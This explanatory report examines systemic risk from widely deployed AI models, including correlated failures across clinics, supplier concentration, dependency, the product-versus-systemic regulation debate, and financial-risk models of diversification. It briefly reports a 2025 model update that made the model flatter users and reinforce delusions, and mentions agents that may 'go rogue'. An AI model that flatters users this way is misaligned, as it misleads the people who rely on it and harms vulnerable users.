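# Systemic risk from widely deployed advanced AI: correlated failure and dependency

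## What systemic risk is and how AI could create it

Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system stops working, rather than just one part whose failure the rest can absorb. The term comes from finance, where the system is the network of banks and markets that moves money around an economy. Researchers, insurers and regulators now also apply it to artificial intelligence, because a very large number of people and organisations rely on a few AI models. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. By OpenAI's own count, which CTV News reported that summer, its models also reach more than two million businesses.

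Many of those businesses use a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model on which developers build many separate applications. The same model may be used in a program that drafts legal letters and another that sorts patients' messages by urgency. The two programs have different makers and customers, but any fault in the model affects both.

### Where the term comes from

*What Is Systemic Risk* (Kaufman and Scott, 2003) gives one of the most cited definitions of systemic risk: the probability of "breakdowns in an entire system", as opposed to breakdowns in its individual parts. The evidence for systemic risk is correlation, meaning that most or all of the parts get into trouble together. In banking, that means many failures clustered in one country or across several.

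By this standard, a failure can be enormous without being systemic. Continental Illinois was the seventh-largest bank in the United States when it failed in 1984, and nearly 2,300 other banks had deposits with it or had lent it money. The federal deposit insurer protected every creditor, so none of those banks lost anything. Kaufman and Scott cite a congressional staff study estimating that, without that protection, only 27 banks would have become insolvent even if creditors had lost sixty cents on the dollar, more than ten times the actual loss. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) reports a similar distinction for AI from Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon. In his view, an insurer may be able to absorb a large loss from one customer but cannot easily price losses that hit many customers at once because an upstream AI provider has failed.

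There is less agreement on what counts as the system and what counts as its breakdown. *The Reduction of Systemic Risk in the United States Financial System* quotes a definition suggested in 2009 by the International Monetary Fund and two other international bodies: a disruption to financial services, caused by damage to all or part of the financial system, that could seriously harm the real economy. This definition shifts the test from how many firms fail to whether people still get the service. In *Defining Systemic Risk Operationally* (2010), John Taylor still found the term too "vague and amorphous" to identify in advance which firms' failures would do wide damage.

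AI makes the problem harder, since one model can serve many systems at the same time. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, give the example of a leading language model with a systematic bias, which would distort hiring, lending and content moderation together. They look for harm that is wide in scale, that can exceed the sum of individual injuries, that may be irreversible, and that spreads through connections nobody can fully predict. (The European Union's AI Act has a narrower legal definition, which covers only risks specific to the most capable models.)

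For AI, the most useful test seems to be whether people still get the service. A model could fail everywhere at once without any system breaking down if each user had a working fallback, meaning a person, procedure or other system that takes over when the AI fails.

### A thousand clinics

Suppose 1,000 clinics each use an AI tool to sort patients' messages by urgency. On any given day, each clinic has a 1% chance of having to turn patients away because its tool fails.

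If the failures are independent, about ten clinics fail on a given day, and their patients go to a clinic nearby. On most days the number of failures falls between four and sixteen, and a day with thirty would come less than once in ten thousand years.

Now suppose the failures are perfectly correlated. On 99 days out of 100 nothing goes wrong, and on the remaining day all 1,000 clinics fail. The average is still ten failures a day. Each clinic still has three or four bad days a year, so no clinic could tell from its own log whether the failures are correlated. But the harm is very different, because when every clinic fails on the same day, patients can't go to another one nearby.

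Real cases lie in between. Engineers call failures correlated when they happen together more often than independent failures would, and even a slight correlation can matter. Suppose a shared fault in the underlying model accounts for a tenth of each clinic's 1% daily risk. About nine clinics fail on an ordinary day, but all of them fail once in a thousand days, or a little more than once every three years. Someone who kept records for a year would probably see only ordinary days.

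With 10,000 clinics, the share that fails on an ordinary day becomes steadier, at around 0.9%, but the shared fault still makes every clinic fail. The correlation floor is the part of a group's combined error that remains however many members join, because their errors are correlated. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) derives a correlation floor for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as placing orders or changing files, rather than only answering questions. When many agents run on one foundation model, adding more agents does not reduce the exposure to that model.

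### The layers beneath an application

A shared fault could come from the chain of software and hardware behind an AI tool. In a clinic, for example, a nurse uses an application that the clinic bought from a software vendor. Connecting software passes the patient's message and record from the application to a foundation model and brings back the answer. The model runs on specialised chips in a cloud company's data centres. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes many other intermediaries that process data, adapt models or monitor them, and notes that they can make the chain much more complex.

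A supplier is "upstream" of the organisations that depend on its inputs, and they are "downstream" of it. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses these terms to map the industry from more than 13,000 public documents. The result looks more like a web than a chain, because the same company can supply cloud computing, train models and sell applications.

Two applications that seem separate can depend on the same model. One clinic's vendor may buy access to a model directly from OpenAI, while another's reaches the same model through Microsoft's cloud, under a different brand, contract and invoice. Such arrangements are fairly common. The map by Cen and colleagues shows IBM renting OpenAI's models for its clients' applications, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reaching them through a Microsoft licence. Even applications built on rival models can depend on the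 same cloud.

Many AI agents can also depend on the same connecting software. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, cites a security flaw that affected every agent on Agentforce, a product of the business-software company Salesforce, and could have leaked customers' data.

Changing vendors may therefore not reduce a buyer's exposure. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) points out that an insurer's exposure is unchanged if the old and new services use the same underlying model. Sharing a model also has a benefit, since one repair reaches everyone who adopts the corrected version.

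### Three routes to failing together

The simplest route is a common-cause failure, in which several components fail from one shared cause. For example, a model provider could release an update overnight that makes every clinic tool using the model rate chest pain as non-urgent by morning, without any error spreading from clinic to clinic. The shared cause can also be a deliberate change. Trout and colleagues recall that in 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later, after many users found that the model flattered them and reinforced delusions.

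In a cascade, one component's failure makes the next one fail. If a faulty AI tool forces one clinic to close, its patients go to the neighbouring clinic, which cannot cope and closes too. The closures can keep spreading this way even if none of the other clinics use AI. Power grids can collapse similarly when a failed line shifts its load onto lines that were already near their limit. AI agents could add new links of this kind wherever one company's agent acts on the output of another's. According to Trout and colleagues, the odd behaviour researchers have seen among groups of interacting agents has so far been short-lived and has caused no catastrophic loss.

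The remaining route is similar errors, which can occur even when systems share no supplier and have no contact with each other. Suppose two clinics use tools built on models from different companies. Both models learned from the same outdated dosing advice on the web, so both recommend the same wrong dose. A monoculture is a population of decision-makers that use the same model, or models alike enough to make similar errors.

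There is some evidence that this happens. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested one OpenAI model and three Anthropic models on 46 difficult science questions, and all four got the same six wrong. The sample is small, and some of the questions may be flawed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers many more models, including one from Google and one from the software company Writer that chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Neither company has publicly stated any direct relationship between the two models. With a figure that high, an undisclosed common origin seems at least possible, in which case the pair would be an example of common cause. It can be hard for outsiders to tell which route led to a shared error.

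Kaufman and Scott divided systemic risk in banking in much the same way, into large shocks that hit everyone, chain reactions, and trouble that spreads among banks with similar risks. They found little evidence of chain reactions that brought down sound banks. Trouble at one bank spread almost exclusively to banks with similar exposures. If that carries over to AI, similarity is a greater concern than chain reactions. But they wrote before the 2008 financial crisis, and part of their explanation was that banks hold capital to absorb losses. An organisation that uses AI has no comparable protection unless it has kept a fallback.

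### Concentration, dependency and substitutability

Concentration is the reliance of many users on few suppliers. Economists often measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index: take each supplier's percentage share of the market, square it, and add up the results. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to each layer of AI supply, with these results as of July 2026:

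| Layer or step | Leading share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | 19% (largest provider) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (three largest) | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | about 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

By these numbers, models are the least concentrated layer. But Trout and colleagues put the combined market share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at about 80%. If the three firms split that share evenly, they would alone produce a concentration score above 2,100, nearly double Akimitsu's figure. The gap most likely comes from Akimitsu's use of traffic on OpenRouter, a service for developers who want to choose among many models and who probably shop around more than a typical company does. Akimitsu also warns that this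 traffic does not cover all model use. The higher estimate is probably closer to the truth for ordinary business users.

Even a good measure of concentration doesn't capture what users would lose if the component they share failed. Dependency is reliance on a component whose loss would stop or degrade an activity. If millions of people plan their holidays with one chatbot, concentration is high, but they hardly depend on it. A hundred hospitals that can no longer read scans without a particular model are a smaller group but far more dependent.

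How deeply a user depends on a component is determined by its substitutability, or how quickly and fully the user can replace it if it is lost. Trout and colleagues say that most application developers keep a backup with a different model provider, ready to take over immediately, so one provider's failure would not take down every application together. This makes outages less worrying, but it helps less when a clinic tool rates chest pain as non-urgent without any visible error, because nothing triggers the switch. And if thousands of applications switch to the same backup provider at once, the surge could overload it and start a cascade of failures.

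Dependencies also differ in how quickly their failure causes harm. If ASML's factories stopped tomorrow, clinics would not be affected that week, because the chips already in data centres would keep working. The shortage would build over months and years, whereas a cloud failure takes effect in minutes. In both cases, the price of what is lost is a poor guide to the harm. Akimitsu's example is gallium, a metal that makes up a negligible part of a chip's cost and comes almost entirely from China. A steep rise in its price would barely change the price of a chip, but manufacturers cannot make the chip without it.

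This can happen without anyone acting carelessly, since each clinic that picks the best available model may be making a sensible choice. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which deals with British financial firms, describes how such choices add up to a shared dependency that no firm can see or remove on its own.

People who accept that account still disagree about what to do. The product view is that AI is best governed by testing each model or application and holding its maker or user responsible for its defects. The systemic view is that advanced AI is an intervention in a system, so someone must also assess the combined effects of all its deployments. A separate question is whether the tools for such an assessment already exist. Finance has methods for estimating how far losses spread from bank to bank, and engineering has methods for finding a shared cause that disables both a machine and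 its backup. Applying these methods to AI may be harder because a clinic, for example, may not know which model its software runs on, whereas a bank can look up who owes it money and how much.

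## Arguments over whether advanced AI is a product or an intervention in a system

Almost everyone in this debate thinks that developers should test their models and that someone should answer for the harm AI does. They disagree about whether that is enough. The case for saying that it isn't comes from several authors, and put together it runs roughly like this:

1. How much harm a model can do depends partly on how many copies of it are running and how alike they are.
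2. Testing one copy reveals neither of these things.
3. When AI agents act with little supervision, it is often unclear who is responsible for what they do, so the threat of a lawsuit may not prevent harm.
4. Some harms build up as many products spread through society, even though each product does little damage on its own.
5. An organisation that adopts a popular model doesn't pay for the exposure this adds for everyone else.

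If all of this is true, a country could test every AI product well, hold every maker liable for defects, and still end up with hospitals that all fail on the same day. Someone would therefore have to assess the deployments together.

### What a test of one copy misses

If a thousand clinics use an AI tool with a 1% failure rate, testing it in one clinic would show that same rate whether the clinics fail independently or all together. A longer or harder test there wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because it would give no information about the other clinics.

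In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a badly tested product. The medical-records company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which happens only once the doctor suspects an infection. A careful trial in a single hospital could have caught that error, but it could not have shown how many other hospitals were relying on the same tool.

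The premise about who bears the harm describes what economists call an externality, a harm that falls on people outside the transaction. Suppose a clinic can buy a popular tool that fails on 0.9% of days or a rarer one that fails on 1%. The popular tool spares it about one bad day every three years, so a sensible manager buys it. But if the neighbouring clinics use the popular tool too, this clinic will be closed on the same days that their patients need somewhere else to go. The tool's price doesn't reflect that harm. The clinic bears part of it, since its own patients are also stranded, and a manager who knew what the neighbours had bought might choose differently, but managers usually don't know.

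### Autonomy and gradual harm

The premises about responsibility and gradual harm appear most clearly in *AI Is Not A Product*, an essay by the AI policy writer Anton Leicht. Product law assumes that a maker sells a tool for a purpose and a user follows or ignores the instructions. The user is at fault for misuse, and the maker is at fault for damage in normal use. Leicht expects this way of assigning fault to fail as agents become more autonomous. Some agents will serve many people at once, some will have instructions so vague that they represent nobody in particular, and some will go rogue.

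For gradual harm, Leicht's example is the claim that smartphones and social media have damaged teenagers' mental health. If the claim is true, no single product launch caused the damage. It came from the spread of many phones and apps, and a regulator who examined each of them separately would probably have approved them all. (The claim itself is still in dispute among researchers, so the example shows how such a harm could escape product rules more than it shows that one has.)

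Leicht also objects that product liability ignores trade-offs. The same knowledge and teaching ability that make a model a good tutor can help a criminal, but product liability gives a company no credit for the people its model has helped. Each interest group will push for limits on the harm it cares about, and together those limits could stifle the technology. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count more than 1,200 AI bills in American state legislatures in 2025, of which almost 150 became law.

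But Leicht recommends policy on the inputs to AI rather than systemic-risk regulation. This policy would consist of rules for the companies that build models, transparency requirements, and attention to who controls the data, computing power and models. Leicht accepts that some preventable harm would follow in the near term. The remedy fits the complaint about trade-offs better than the example of the phones. Closer supervision of phone makers and their supplies would not have revealed what years of use were doing to teenagers. Similarly, rules on AI inputs would not by themselves show how many hospitals depend on one model.

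Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, came closer to the systemic view in her testimony to Canada's parliament on the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill that never became law (recorded on openparliament.ca). She objected that both the bill and the European Union's rules took a product-safety approach, in which companies check whether their own products can harm individuals. She was worried about the "equilibrium of our financial, economic, regulatory and political domains" once large numbers of autonomous agents are buying, selling and running websites. She gave automated trading and social media as examples of this already happening.

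She proposed that every regulator work out how AI affects its own ability to do its job. A financial regulator would ask whether it could still keep markets liquid, and a competition authority whether it could still prevent collusion. This approach is practical because each regulator already knows its own system. It would be worse at finding a model that several sectors share, since no regulator would be looking at all of those sectors.

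The longest academic case for going beyond products is by Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024), in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. They give four reasons to regulate AI as a technology as well as in its applications:

- Many of the risks are inherent in the technology, so they arise wherever people use it.
- A separate law for each harm would be slow and costly, and would leave gaps.
- Developers cannot ensure that people use a general-purpose model only as intended, and it is hard to contain a model after release.
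- New harms will appear that no legislator has thought of, and broad oversight may catch some of them.

These are mostly arguments for acting earlier, while a company is still designing and training a model. Arbel and colleagues use "systemic" to mean regulation at the level of the technology, which could include regulating a single model with one user. They come closest to correlated failure when they discuss discrimination. A biased human recruiter affects one firm, whereas biased algorithms throughout the economy could interact and compound one another's effects. That is a good reason to examine deployments together, but the four main reasons don't depend on it.

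### The comparison with public health

The phrase "intervention in a system" has a more exact meaning in public health. Researchers there use the term "complex interventions" for measures, such as a tobacco ban or a new school curriculum, that have several interacting parts and aim to change how people behave. Britain's Medical Research Council publishes guidance on developing and evaluating them. *Embracing complexity when developing and evaluating AI responsibly*, a health researcher's post on the forum LessWrong, proposes applying the same methods to AI.

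The post's examples show why the effect of such an intervention is hard to predict from its design. When a government banned multi-buy discounts on alcohol, retailers responded by cutting the price of single items. Group programmes for teenagers at risk can backfire because the teenagers introduce one another to risky behaviour. In both cases, the intervention may work as intended in each shop or session, but the outcome still depends on how everybody else responds.

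Applied to AI, the method would require a developer to state in advance how a system is meant to change people's behaviour, measure what happens in real use, with control groups where possible, and then revise the system. This is a sensible addition to laboratory tests, and it could detect gradual changes such as nurses losing the habit of checking urgency themselves. To detect effects that pass between clinics, researchers would need to assign the tool to whole towns at random, because comparing neighbouring clinics would miss the patients who move between them.

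Trials are worse at detecting rare shared faults, which a year-long trial would probably miss. The public-health comparison therefore supports the premise about gradual harm quite well, but for correlated failure it must be supplemented by methods that can estimate the risk of events nobody has yet observed.

### The case for the product view

Product rules identify a specific thing to test and a specific party to hold responsible, which is probably the best reason to keep them whatever else a government adds. A tester has to know what the product is, what it is for and what counts as failure, and a court needs a defendant. A clinic that receives a faulty triage tool can sue its vendor, and the vendor can demand a repair from the model's developer. If responsibility is assigned to "the system" instead, nobody may be responsible in practice.

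Regulation can target AI models or the products built on them. Arbel and colleagues report that in 2023 a representative of IBM, Christina Montgomery, asked the United States Congress to regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying technology. They think following this advice would be "a grave mistake". *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) takes a position between the two: a company that builds a coding assistant or a general-purpose agent can make the product much more capable than the underlying model, and should then test and safeguard it much as a model developer would. Existing law on liability, data and consumer protection often requires this.

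Deployers can also add safeguards that a model developer cannot. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with phishing, in which an attacker sends a persuasive email to trick an employee into giving up a password. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is a marketer or a thief. Email filters, browser protections and staff training work regardless of who wrote the message. In the clinic, the nurse and the vendor who set up the tool are best placed to notice that it has classified chest pain as non-urgent. They can add a rule that sends every case of chest pain to a human.

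If clinics that share a model add different rules, their failures should coincide less often. This is a valid objection to the systemic view, which can imply that identical models produce identical outcomes. How much the different rules help depends on whether deployers add their own checks or accept the vendor's default settings, which would be the same everywhere.

The third argument is that AI will spread slowly enough for regulators to learn from small accidents before a large one can happen. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric motors for nearly forty years, until owners rebuilt them around production lines. Workflows, laws and habits have to change before a new capability affects many people, and organisations doing dangerous work move slowly for good reason.

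Narayanan and Kapoor only partly support the product view. They want regulators to focus on how people use AI and to leave its development mostly alone. But they list systemic risks that go beyond any one AI system, including entrenched discrimination and the loss of social trust. They also warn that when many applications rely on one model, an attacker can exploit the same weakness in all of them. They favour a policy of resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that a society can absorb it and keep working. Their proposed measures include early-warning systems, compulsory incident reports, more competition among model suppliers and stronger defences against known risks.

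None of this is product testing. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that resilience requires more coordination than restricting a few AI companies, since governments must pass laws, find money and work across agencies. They call the American government's record on this underwhelming. They disagree with Arbel and colleagues mainly about precaution. They oppose restricting companies over harms that have not yet happened, particularly when the restriction falls on toolmakers and a less restrictive remedy exists.

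### Is AI spreading slowly?

Critics have mostly attacked the claim that AI will be adopted slowly. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by Scott Alexander and colleagues, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious adopters, when the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital may take years to approve a sepsis predictor, but a doctor can open ChatGPT during a lunch break. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another reply, adds that slow adoption reflects how institutions work and reveals very little about the technology.

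Data from 2026 partly support each side. Narayanan and Kapoor relied on an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, though for at most 3.5% of working hours. *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026) reports that the share had reached 62% by May 2026. Nearly nine in ten users use it every week, but only about a quarter use it every day. Two surveys found that close to half of workers use it at work and that the share is rising, while another found a decline.

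Firms seem to be adopting AI more slowly. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) used a US Census Bureau survey covering November 2025 to January 2026 and found that only 18% of firms used AI in any part of the business. Of those, 57% used it in three functions or fewer, and 2% reported cutting jobs because of it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds no large-scale job losses in overall employment data so far.

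People have taken up AI quickly, but organisations have changed slowly. For the economy as a whole, Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is holding up reasonably well. It is less reassuring about correlated failure, because large firms matter more there than the average firm. Among very large firms in finance, information and professional services, between 50% and 60% already use AI. A fault those firms share could affect far more people than one would expect from the 18% figure.

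Bonney and colleagues also found employees using AI in 23% of firms, more than the share of firms that use it in a business function. Employees can use AI where the firm has not adopted it, as Alexander and colleagues describe among doctors. Such a firm may depend on AI without its managers knowing. But most use is still shallow enough that somebody remembers how to do the work without AI and can take over if it fails. The argument from slow diffusion gets weaker as those people retire or lose practice.

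Slow change also helps only if someone notices the harm along the way. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point when they contrast transport with social media. After a car crash, investigators can usually trace the cause, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. With social media, researchers still argue over what caused what, and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Everybody would see a nationwide outage, as they would a crash, but a slightly wrong dose that thousands of clinics recommend might go unnoticed even over decades of slow adoption.

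### Is "systemic" too vague to regulate?

If nobody can say in advance what counts as a systemic risk, a regulator with power over systemic risks has power over almost anything. The literature partly supports this objection, because authors use "system" to mean quite different things. For Arbel and colleagues it is the technology, and for Hadfield it is a market or a political order. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, follows an engineering tradition in which the system is the model, its software, its operators and the organisation around them. Safety in that sense is a property of, for example, one hospital using one tool, so a good deployer could achieve it without any regulator looking across hospitals.

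Gaske (2023), writing in a Vanderbilt University law journal, argues that regulation should put systemic risk ahead of clarity, because foundation models change what kind of systemic risk is possible. Clear rules also have drawbacks. Hacker and colleagues point out that under European law an older model can lose its classification as a systemic risk when newer models overtake it, even if people use it just as before.

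A better reply is to narrow the question. A regulator could ask what share of hospitals would stop admitting patients if a given model went down for a day, and act only if that share exceeded a published threshold. Officials would still have to choose the threshold, but companies could challenge it in court. This test would also limit what the systemic view can justify. Rules based on a broad worry about AI and social trust would need a separate argument.

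### Would the same argument apply to cloud computing?

Conventional software and cloud services can also create systemic risk. Many organisations run the same operating system, and Narayanan and Kapoor recall that in the 2000s worms spread across the world through flaws in Microsoft Windows. The cloud is also concentrated, and Ramzanali (2025), in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, regards it as a more immediate economic concern than chips or content.

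People usually raise this objection as a reason to do nothing special about AI, but it could equally be a reason to supervise any component that enough essential services share. It does seem odd to worry about a hospital's language model while ignoring the cloud it runs on. AI outages are fairly similar to other outages, but AI's errors make it a special case because, unlike most cloud outages, they can go unnoticed, and rival companies' models can share them.

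### Would heavy rules entrench the largest suppliers?

Licensing requirements could increase the systemic risk they are meant to reduce if they drive out smaller developers. A large company can easily handle a licensing process that takes a year and a team of lawyers, but a newcomer may not survive it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) also cites regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer its own regulator, as one reason for lawmakers to hold back.

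This objection applies to Arbel and colleagues. They favour government approval before release, and they consider open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, a suitable target for regulation or even prohibition because dangerous models would be hard to recall. But a ban would move many users onto a few commercial models, so a flaw in one of those models would affect more people. Someone who fears misuse and someone who fears correlated failure can therefore both call themselves advocates of systemic regulation but want opposite policies on open-source AI.

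The objection is weaker against lighter rules. Requiring hospitals to keep a fallback puts no burden on a new model supplier, and a register of which essential services use which model puts very little. Either rule might even help newcomers, because a hospital that must show it can switch has a reason to try a second supplier.

### One good model or many worse ones?

Diversity has a drawback if the alternatives are worse. If all thousand clinics share one model that fails one day in a thousand, an average of one clinic closes per day. If they divide evenly among ten models that each fail independently one day in a hundred, an average of ten clinics close per day, so the shared model seems ten times better.

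Whether the shared model is better depends on how harm grows with the number of clinics that close at once. Suppose the clinics that stay open can absorb the patients of up to 300 closed ones. With ten models, the clinics run out of room only when at least four models fail on the same day, which happens about once in 1,400 years. With the shared model, every clinic closes and every patient is stranded about once every three years. Using ten less reliable models is then much safer, even though it causes ten times as many closures.

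Spare capacity does not help with a wrong dose, however. Each patient who receives it is harmed regardless of how many others are, so the best available model is the right choice even if everybody uses it. The objection therefore holds for harms that simply add up, but not for those that become much worse once they exceed what neighbours can absorb. Real models also share some errors, so ten of them would give less protection than ten independent ones, and it is important to measure how much their errors overlap.

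### Antibiotics, governed both ways

Medicine already combines the two views. It treats each antibiotic as a product, which a regulator approves separately after trials show that it cures infections and is acceptably safe. The manufacturer is liable for defects, and the doctor for careless prescribing. No health authority proposes to abandon this approach.

A trial with a few thousand patients cannot show how fast bacteria will become resistant to an antibiotic, because that depends on how much of the drug doctors and farmers use over many years. Resistance to one drug can also protect bacteria against related drugs, much as models from different companies can share an error. The patient who takes the drug benefits, but resistance largely harms other people. So health authorities also manage total use. Laboratories track resistance in samples from patients, the World Health Organization lists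 certain antibiotics to hold in reserve, and the European Union has banned using antibiotics to make farm animals grow faster.

The two kinds of rule sometimes conflict. For a very sick patient with an unidentified infection, a drug that kills many kinds of bacteria is often the safest choice, but doctors who always chose it would speed up resistance. For this reason, many hospitals have specialists who review prescriptions. AI could produce a similar conflict. A strict product standard might lead every clinic to use the model that passes by the widest margin, while a regulator considering all the clinics together might prefer that some use the second-best model.

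The comparison with antibiotics has limits. Laboratories can measure resistance, but no authority routinely measures how many essential services depend on one model. Resistance also builds up over years and gives some warning, while a faulty update can reach every clinic that uses the model overnight, so preparation matters more for AI than for antibiotics. And although wide use makes an antibiotic less effective, it makes a model's failures larger without necessarily making them more frequent.

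Antibiotics do show that a government can hold both views at once. What remains in dispute is whether a second layer of rules for AI would prevent enough harm to justify its cost, and that depends on facts about which the two sides should expect different things:

| Question | If product rules are enough | If a second layer is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Do different AI models make the same mistakes? | Rarely, so a second supplier is a real backup | Often, so a second supplier helps only with outages |
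| Do groups of AI agents behave as tests of single agents suggest? | Mostly | No, with swings or failures that appear only in groups |
| How far do real disruptions spread? | They are short, and users switch or cope | They reach organisations that believed they were independent |
| Can users do without their AI? | Most know what they depend on and have a fallback | Many cannot name the model or replace it in time |

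The answers may well differ between sectors, so product rules could be enough for marketing software but not for hospitals. The absence of a disaster so far is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If a serious shared failure happened about once every ten years on average, there would still be about a 74% chance of going three years without one.

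## Models from finance: diversification, contagion and system-wide importance

Bank supervisors have developed several methods for estimating how losses coincide and spread, based on three quantities. An exposure is what a bank could lose if somebody fails to pay, a loss is what it actually loses, and a capital buffer is the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors suffer. If a bank lends a builder $10 million and gets back $6 million, its exposure is $10 million and its loss is $4 million. It survives if its buffer is larger than the loss.

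For AI, an exposure is work that relies on a model, a loss is the harm caused when the model fails, and a buffer is whatever keeps the work going despite the failure. These analogies fit some financial methods much better than others.

### The correlation floor

Holding shares in many companies is less risky than holding shares in one, because one company's bad year is often another's good year. But a recession hurts most companies together, and holding more of them doesn't reduce that risk. Similarly, using several AI models reduces the risk from errors particular to one model, but not from errors they share.

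Take N models whose errors average out to zero over many questions. The variance s² measures how large each model's errors typically are. The correlation r measures how far two models' errors move together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (in lockstep). The variance of the models' average error follows in four steps:

1. The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. There are N variances of s² and N(N − 1) ordered pairs, each with a covariance of r·s².
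2. The summed errors therefore have a variance of N·s² + N(N − 1)·r·s².
3. Averaging divides the sum by N, which divides its variance by N². That leaves s²/N + (N − 1)·r·s²/N.
4. Rearranging gives (1 − r)s²/N + r·s².

As N grows, (1 − r)s²/N shrinks towards zero, but r·s², the correlation floor, stays the same. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) apply the formula to language models that trade shares. In their tests, the floor was about half of a single model's variance.

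The same formula gives an effective number of independent members, which is the number of fully independent models whose average would have the same variance. Setting s²/n equal to the result above and solving for n gives N/(1 + (N − 1)r). In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) found an average correlation of 0.68 between runs of the same small model. Ten such runs are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent forecasters. A thousand would be equivalent to less than 1.5, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r.

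Some models make far more decisions than others, so a model's exposure is its share of all decisions. The sum of the squared shares then replaces 1/N in the formula. This sum is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (H) again, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the variance becomes s² times ((1 − r)H + r). If H is 0.21, roughly what three equal firms with 80% of the market would produce, and r is 0.40, which Begin and colleagues measured between different model families, halving the concentration would cut the variance by about 12%, while halving the correlation would cut it by 30%. Begin and colleagues tested small models on common misconceptions, so the correlation between leading models may be quite different. But the calculation suggests that breaking up large suppliers would achieve fairly little if the new suppliers made the same mistakes.

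The formula has a serious weakness when failures are rare. In the earlier example of a thousand clinics, a shared fault accounted for a tenth of each clinic's 1% daily risk. The correlation between any two clinics is then about 0.1, which makes the thousand clinics equivalent to only ten independent ones. But the number of failures varies little from day to day except on the rare day when every clinic fails, so a correlation estimated from a year of records would probably be close to zero. The formula is therefore more useful for everyday errors, which researchers can count, than for a bad update that has not happened yet.

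### The regulator's dilemma

Banks usually reduce their own risk by spreading their investments. Nicholas Beale and colleagues showed in *Individual versus Systemic Risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (2011) that banks can become more likely to fail together if they all spread their investments in the same way. The safest choice for each bank may therefore not be the safest for the banking system.

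Two hospitals choosing an AI model can face the same problem. Model A fails 1% of the time and model B 2%, independently of each other. If both hospitals choose A, they fail together 1% of the time. If one switches to B, they fail together only 0.02% of the time, but the expected number of failures rises from 0.02 to 0.03.

Whether the hospitals should split depends on how much worse a joint failure is. If only one fails, the other acts as a buffer by taking its patients. Let the harm be 1 when only one hospital fails and C when both do. The expected harm is 0.01 × C if they share model A and 0.0296 + 0.0002 × C if they split, so splitting is better once C is above about three.

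Suppose each hospital counts only the harm to its own patients, and the harm from a joint failure is split equally between the two hospitals' patients. The second hospital then gains from switching to B only when C is above about four. When C is between three and four, the city would be better off if one hospital switched, but neither has a reason to. Above four, a hospital would switch by itself if it knew its neighbour's choice, so a regulator could achieve a lot just by publishing which model each hospital uses.

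Beale and colleagues' point about spreading investments also has a close counterpart in AI. Suppose three hospitals have access to three models, each of which fails independently 1% of the time. If each hospital uses a different model, all three hospitals fail together one time in a million. If every hospital runs all three models and follows the majority, each fails only when at least two models do, or about 0.03% of the time. This makes each hospital more than thirty times safer, but whenever one fails, they all do, so all three fail together about 300 times as often.

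That trade may still be worthwhile. Single failures become so rare that the shared arrangement does less expected harm unless losing all three hospitals is about a hundred times as bad as losing one. That might be true if they had the city's only emergency departments, but it would not be true of three marketing firms.

### Hiring with a shared algorithm

In both hospital examples, sharing a model is harmful only when the model fails. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) found in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can do harm even when it works normally.

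In their main model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm that its rival can also use. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas the two human evaluators make independent errors. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the candidate it ranks highest among those still available.

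If both firms use the algorithm, whichever hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. With its own independent evaluator, it would often get that evaluator's first choice. A firm may still prefer the algorithm because it might hire first, and then the algorithm's greater accuracy helps. But a more accurate first pick also leaves a weaker pool for the rival, and neither firm takes that into account.

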